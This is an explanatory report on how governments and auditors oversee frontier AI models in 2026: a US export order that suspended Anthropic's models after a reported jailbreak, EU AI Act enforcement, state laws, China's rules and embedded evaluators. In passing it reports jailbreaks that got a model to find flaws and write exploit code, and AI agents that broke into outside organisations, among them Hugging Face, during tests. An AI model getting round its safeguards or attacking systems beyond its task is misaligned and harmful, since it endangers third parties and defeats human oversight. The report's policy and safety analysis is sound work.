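The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

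British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight. As worded, the letter also shut out UK AISI staff, who had been testing Fable 5's safeguards, unless they obtained a licence.

It is uncertain whether the law allows such an order. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives its answers but never the model, so it is unclear what Anthropic exports by giving access. One possibility, discussed in an essay for the Harvard Law Review blog, is that the answers count as the controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and the department's export bureau had taken the position that potential access alone is not a release. In principle, the department could instead have placed the models on its published control list.

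Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Anthropic complied, and there is no sign that a court considered the question before the department withdrew the order.

### What the government knew

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had told the company about a possible jailbreak, but only verbally. Anthropic later identified the source as Amazon's report, in which researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then found several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

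Anthropic did not deny that this had happened but argued that it did not matter. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the demonstration could produce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those tests were sound, the bypass gave an attacker only what other products already offered. The government has not published any evidence to the contrary.

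Officials still had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users, and a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one.

UK AISI had also found weaknesses. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to test it), wrote on launch day that his team had obtained harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic replied that no tester had yet found one and that no developer could currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the British findings influenced the order.

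A ban on foreign access was an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign spy. The ban dealt with the weakness only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had to shut everyone out.

### The terms of the return

The department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Starting with Mythos 5 makes sense if the department was mainly concerned about who would get the model, because it knew every organisation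 on the list, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Anthropic worked closely with the government while training a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's measure, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick justified lifting the controls on the grounds that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

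Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for government research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed in early June, the two sides would at least have had a common way to argue about the finding's severity.

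### The US centre's part

The only public account of what the US centre did comes from Anthropic, the company under review. It wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre does not appear to have published its own report, so outsiders cannot tell how long it tested, what it tried or whether its view affected Lutnick's decision.

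If Anthropic reported the centre's view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the shutdown. That would weaken the case for the order, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

There is no sign that Lutnick consulted the centre before he acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order had neither received nor needed an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The centre's known work on the fix therefore came after the department had used its power.

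### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

The government asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so in late June and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Axios reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

OpenAI agreed to the delay although it disliked the process. Two weeks earlier, the official who requested it had acted against a competitor that reportedly refused a similar request. That gave his request to OpenAI more weight, but nobody has shown that it was why OpenAI agreed, and the company may have wanted good relations with the government anyway. By contrast, OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

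The voluntary process was already in place when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google first released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the government early access. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reported that Argon was part of the government's pre-release access process. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider release would wait until Google had finished testing with federal agencies and trusted partners. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

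Argon therefore entered federal review, but neither Google nor the government appears to have disclosed how the review ended, what the agencies found, or whether the NSA designated Argon a covered frontier model. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model, but Digital Trends reported that Google was still arranging that access on the day it announced the restricted release. The agencies may have had only the 13 days before general release, or they may have started earlier without any announcement.

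### A veto without rules

One reading of these events is that Washington already has an effective veto, even though review is called voluntary. The Commerce Department took a globally used product offline in one evening, without a new law or a hearing. The June order did not require government approval, but when the model returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

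The threat of another shutdown can also put pressure on companies even if the government doesn't send another letter. Before the shutdown, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies that stayed out of the voluntary framework might face informal pressure. The Congressional Research Service has since suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance. Bove noted that the possibility of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

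The power has large gaps as a veto, though. It controls exports, so a company that could reliably verify nationality might keep serving Americans. It would not stop American staff from using a dangerous model inside the company. It would come too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A company more willing than Anthropic to go to court might also persuade a judge that access to a model is not an export.

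The evidence better supports the opposite reading, that an order aimed at one company without published criteria is not a system of oversight. The department did not publish the order or say what would make another model subject to one. If Anthropic's tests were right, competitors' models with the same ability stayed on sale. Mayer Brown warned in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the order had created uncertainty for AI and cloud-computing companies. A developer preparing a release in July 2026 could not have learned from the Anthropic case how strong its safeguards had to be.

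The lack of criteria also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic was suing over that decision. The administration may have acted only on Amazon's warning, and outsiders could have checked this if there had been a published threshold and a written finding. The EU's powers to restrict a model rest on a statute written for AI, unlike the power the administration used.

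The US government can thus stop a release, at least temporarily, but it has no settled way of deciding when it should. There is a case for keeping this power flexible, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance and a jailbreak may need a response within hours. These reasons support a quick, temporary suspension, but they don't justify keeping the grounds for it secret after the company has fixed the problem.

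Even on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. At the end of June it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This position suited Anthropic, which had just lost access to its best products, and equal rules would also bind its competitors. But they would constrain Anthropic too, since a regulator with clear authority could have blocked Fable 5 before launch, when the administration's attempts at persuasion failed.

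## What changes when a public body has legal powers?

The European Union already had a statutory process for restricting unsafe models when Anthropic called in June 2026 for one to block them. The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a company to withdraw a model, and its AI Office does the daily work. Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported.

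### Which models the strictest rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

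The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. This threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the number before anyone tests the model. But it is crude, because better methods can produce the same capabilities with less computing power. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and it can also change the threshold.

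A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 52. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). In the United States, by contrast, the threshold for a covered frontier model is secret and a developer may choose whether to ask about it.

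All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Publishing the weights does not exempt them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

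The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence as a risk, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### How a company's framework becomes evidence

The Act states these duties in general terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that shows companies one way to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The Commission describes the third chapter, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few providers with systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

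Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, built the chapter around a document that most frontier developers already had, the safety framework. A company that follows it takes these steps:

1. It writes a framework that includes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies each model's systemic risks and estimates how likely and how severe they are.
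3. It compares the result with its criteria and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a Model Report before it puts the model on the market.

The report covers the risks, the safeguards, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The company does not need the Commission's approval before release. It still sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. But the AI Office, unlike British and American testers, has the right to read the company's reasons and ask for better ones.

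The third step is also relevant to Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge, because Anthropic remains a signatory of a code under which it proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Anthropic still defines "acceptable", so how much this matters in practice depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge a weak definition.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories that August. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but no agreed way to prove it has met them.

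The Code requires each company to have its models evaluated by independent outsiders, whom the company chooses. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates, but a model with clearly new abilities should not qualify. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a shortage of them would excuse the companies whose models most need testing.

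Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring may report an incident late and still meet the deadline.

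### The powers in force since August 2026

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check compliance; the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through its interface or other means, including source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
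| 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | For an intentional or negligent breach, or for not complying with a step under the other three articles |

The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request made under Article 93. For measures to reduce a risk, the Commission's *Article 93* also requires that an evaluation has first raised "serious and substantiated concern". It sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall. On the wording alone, the Commission might be able to have a model withdrawn without testing it, though a court reviewing the decision would probably expect strong evidence. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce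 a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and fine the provider for breaking it.

Unlike the American export order of June 2026, a European order would have to be based on duties the company could read in advance, and the company could challenge it in the EU's courts. It would also apply in fewer countries, because a recall under the Act removes a model only from the EU market.

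A provider that breaches the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (its total sales) in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The fines of up to 7 per cent often mentioned in news reports are for banned uses of AI.

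The $1.5 billion is the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code, which gives companies a financial reason to sign it.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he had a close view of the letters, but his clients have an interest in the matter. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of letters. One asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither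 published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request unanswered under a different part of the Act, which covers AI systems. But under Article 101, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for not complying with a request.

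The Commission has not published the recipients' names. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that it had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Sparing cooperative companies a formal letter saves work on both sides, but it leaves part of the supervision in private conversations that the public cannot follow.

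OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

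The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of that date, it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model under these rules.

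### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

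The Act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which supports the Commission's case, since an agent that attacks a real company is certainly operating in the real world. But neither developer had planned such a test, and the Act defines the phrase in terms of deliberate trials of an AI system. The Commission's second argument does not depend on the model having escaped. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that come from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale when the incident happened than for one that had never been released.

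If the companies' reading prevailed, the AI Office would supervise models on the market but have little authority over the months when a developer tests and uses its newest model internally. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during such periods. Only a court can settle which reading is correct, and that may take years.

### Can the AI Office test a model?

In 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The member's question followed news about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August.

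The AI Office's unit of forty people is not small by the standards of public AI testing. But while UK AISI's staff can concentrate on research and testing, the unit must also read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases that will withstand court challenges from companies with large legal departments.

The AI Office has outside help. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired specialists, including the American research group METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, independent experts may carry out evaluations for the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the office also has tools through which whistleblowers and others can send complaints, and a new lead scientific adviser for testing.

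In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to a designation or an evaluation. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The members serve part time and in a personal capacity, so they can advise on a test more easily than run one.

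Nothing public by early December showed that the AI Office had evaluated a frontier model under Article 92. For now, the office is better placed to notice gaps or contradictions in a company's documents than to discover that a model is more dangerous than the company believes. The reverse is true of UK AISI, which found Astra's unrequested attacks.

### California and New York

Two American states, California and New York, have made safety frameworks compulsory without setting up a body to test models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would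 bring it closer to the Californian law, and the two now overlap heavily.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The developer must publish it and comply with it | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
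| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own; general labour law applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Testing by the state | None | None |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer solely because it did not follow its own safety framework. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a deception case at the FTC. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not any customer relied on them, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

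However, companies still write their own commitments and can change them. SB 53 allows material changes as long as the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge under this rule without breaking the law. A company can also keep its ambitious promises separate from its legally binding ones. OpenAI, for example, has a statutory Frontier Governance Framework and a voluntary Preparedness Framework, and breaking a promise in the latter might not count as a statutory breach. Penalties for breaking specific commitments also give every developer some reason to write vaguer ones.

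SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the break-in might not qualify. The EU's Code covers this case more clearly, with its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

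California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU does not clearly go this far. The state learns something about models that nobody outside the company can use, but it has to take the summaries largely on trust because the law gives the office no right to run the models and does not require an independent audit.

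Whistleblowers are therefore especially important under SB 53, because they may be the only people who can contradict a summary. The law forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

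The penalties are small for these companies. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, and New York's $3 million in about half an hour. Fines could add up over repeated violations, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might drive customers away, but the fines alone would not deter a profitable release. New York's new office may come to matter more than the state's fines. It can write detailed rules and will publish a yearly report, and developers must register with it. Federal bills could still override both states' laws.

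### China

Unlike the EU and the two American states, China requires a form of clearance before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but in practice a provider waits for the regulator to accept it before launching the service. The regulator can therefore hold back a product by not accepting the filing.

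The provider, or an agency it hires, tests the model first. A technical standard requires at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Officials can then test the model with their own questions. Much of the testing concerns political content, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and the rest covers discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights and reliability. A model could pass all these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because the standard was not designed to measure that.

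The Interim Measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the Chinese public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing. The Chinese state controls public chatbots much more tightly than any Western government does, but this filing procedure gives it no more information about internal use than SB 53 gives California.

In China, mostly voluntary promises cover frontier risks, as they did in the West before 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, to have people test their models before release by attacking them, and to be more open about their safety work. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed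 the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul that May.

Several institutions test for these risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese organisations launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, is a network of existing bodies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the most active testers. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested Chinese and foreign models for skills such as hacking, biological knowledge and persuasion. The laboratory also develops its own models.

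## Can outside auditors check what companies and institutes do not?

Safety institutes mostly test models, while regulators such as the EU AI Office mostly read the documents that companies send them. Neither regularly checks inside a company whether it does what it says. External auditors could do this, and since September 2026 the leading American developers have promised to bring them in. So far, the companies have chosen their own auditors and negotiated what those auditors may see and publish.

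### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose a developer says it monitors everything its models do inside the company. An evaluator might test the monitor by having a model attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitor catches it. An auditor would check whether the company uses the monitor as promised. She could compare a list of internal deployments with the monitor's logs and ask the staff on duty how they handled a sample of alerts. The monitor might do well in the evaluator's test even if the company had left it off for one research team.

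Tests just before release also come too late for some dangers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

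In practice, the same people often both test models and audit the developer. For example, the "embedded evaluators" who have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI test models, and their tasks also include checking the company's monitoring and its claims about safety.

### What an audit needs

Auditors of frontier AI have much less to check against than accountants, who can compare a company's books with published accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were talking about "auditing" before the science could support it. She wrote that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such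 tests.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that auditors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. An auditor could establish today, from the logs, whether a monitor covers every internal coding agent. The claim that a model is unlikely to escape human control is much harder to audit, because it rests on a judgement about what the model might do in situations that have not yet occurred. Cotra's warning therefore applies more to audits of a model's safety than to audits of a company's controls.

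An auditor also needs access to staff, logs and internal models. Employees can tell the auditor which logs are missing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Outside auditors also need freedom to publish unwelcome findings and payment that does not depend on the result. Developers accept much of this in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other two conditions are sufficient access, including to information about how it trained its models,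 and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about anything a company withholds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of control:

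1. Internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model gains access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. The team determines whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
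4. A board committee. Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and see that the company deals with any problems.

This arrangement is familiar in banks and other large companies. Its main advantage is that auditors report bad news to directors who don't run the product teams. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, so the directors could read the report and approve the release anyway.

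The text gives even less detail about the auditors. According to the National Law Review, it sets no qualifications, independence test or methods for them, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit, but probably not against one that commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

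The companies accepted deadlines on 3 December under which they are to hire auditors a month before they commit to minimum standards for internal controls, so an auditor may start work before the standards exist. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards, which could create antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

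### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei had proposed a more demanding arrangement in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which each frontier company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei suggested METR as an example of such a team and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

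Anthropic was the first to bring in such a team. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

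METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic has defined.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

At levels 2 and 3, evaluators may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they do not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does not have this right while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

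The companies had wanted more control than these terms give Anthropic. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Amodei had written weeks earlier that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more open in its talks with some evaluators.

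Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not apply to all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not the right to approve whole reports.

### What METR could tell the public

A separate METR review at Anthropic shows what outsiders with unusual access can find out, and how much of it a company may keep from the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

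METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, partly because the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models in the calculation, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

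Anthropic's policy also uses a doubled pace of progress as one test of whether a model is "highly capable", a classification that would make outside review of some risk reports compulsory. METR's best estimate is right at a doubling, with a range that extends well above and below it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). As an outside evaluator, METR had compared Anthropic's claim with internal evidence and publicly disagreed with part of it. Government institutes have rarely been able to do this, because they usually receive a model rather than the company's research records.

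However, the public cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

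McCandlish's second reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the danger METR was studying. But the same reason also applies to the facts a sceptical reader would most want to see. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. Readers who accept its conclusions still have to trust METR's judgement, though METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer than Anthropic does.

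### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
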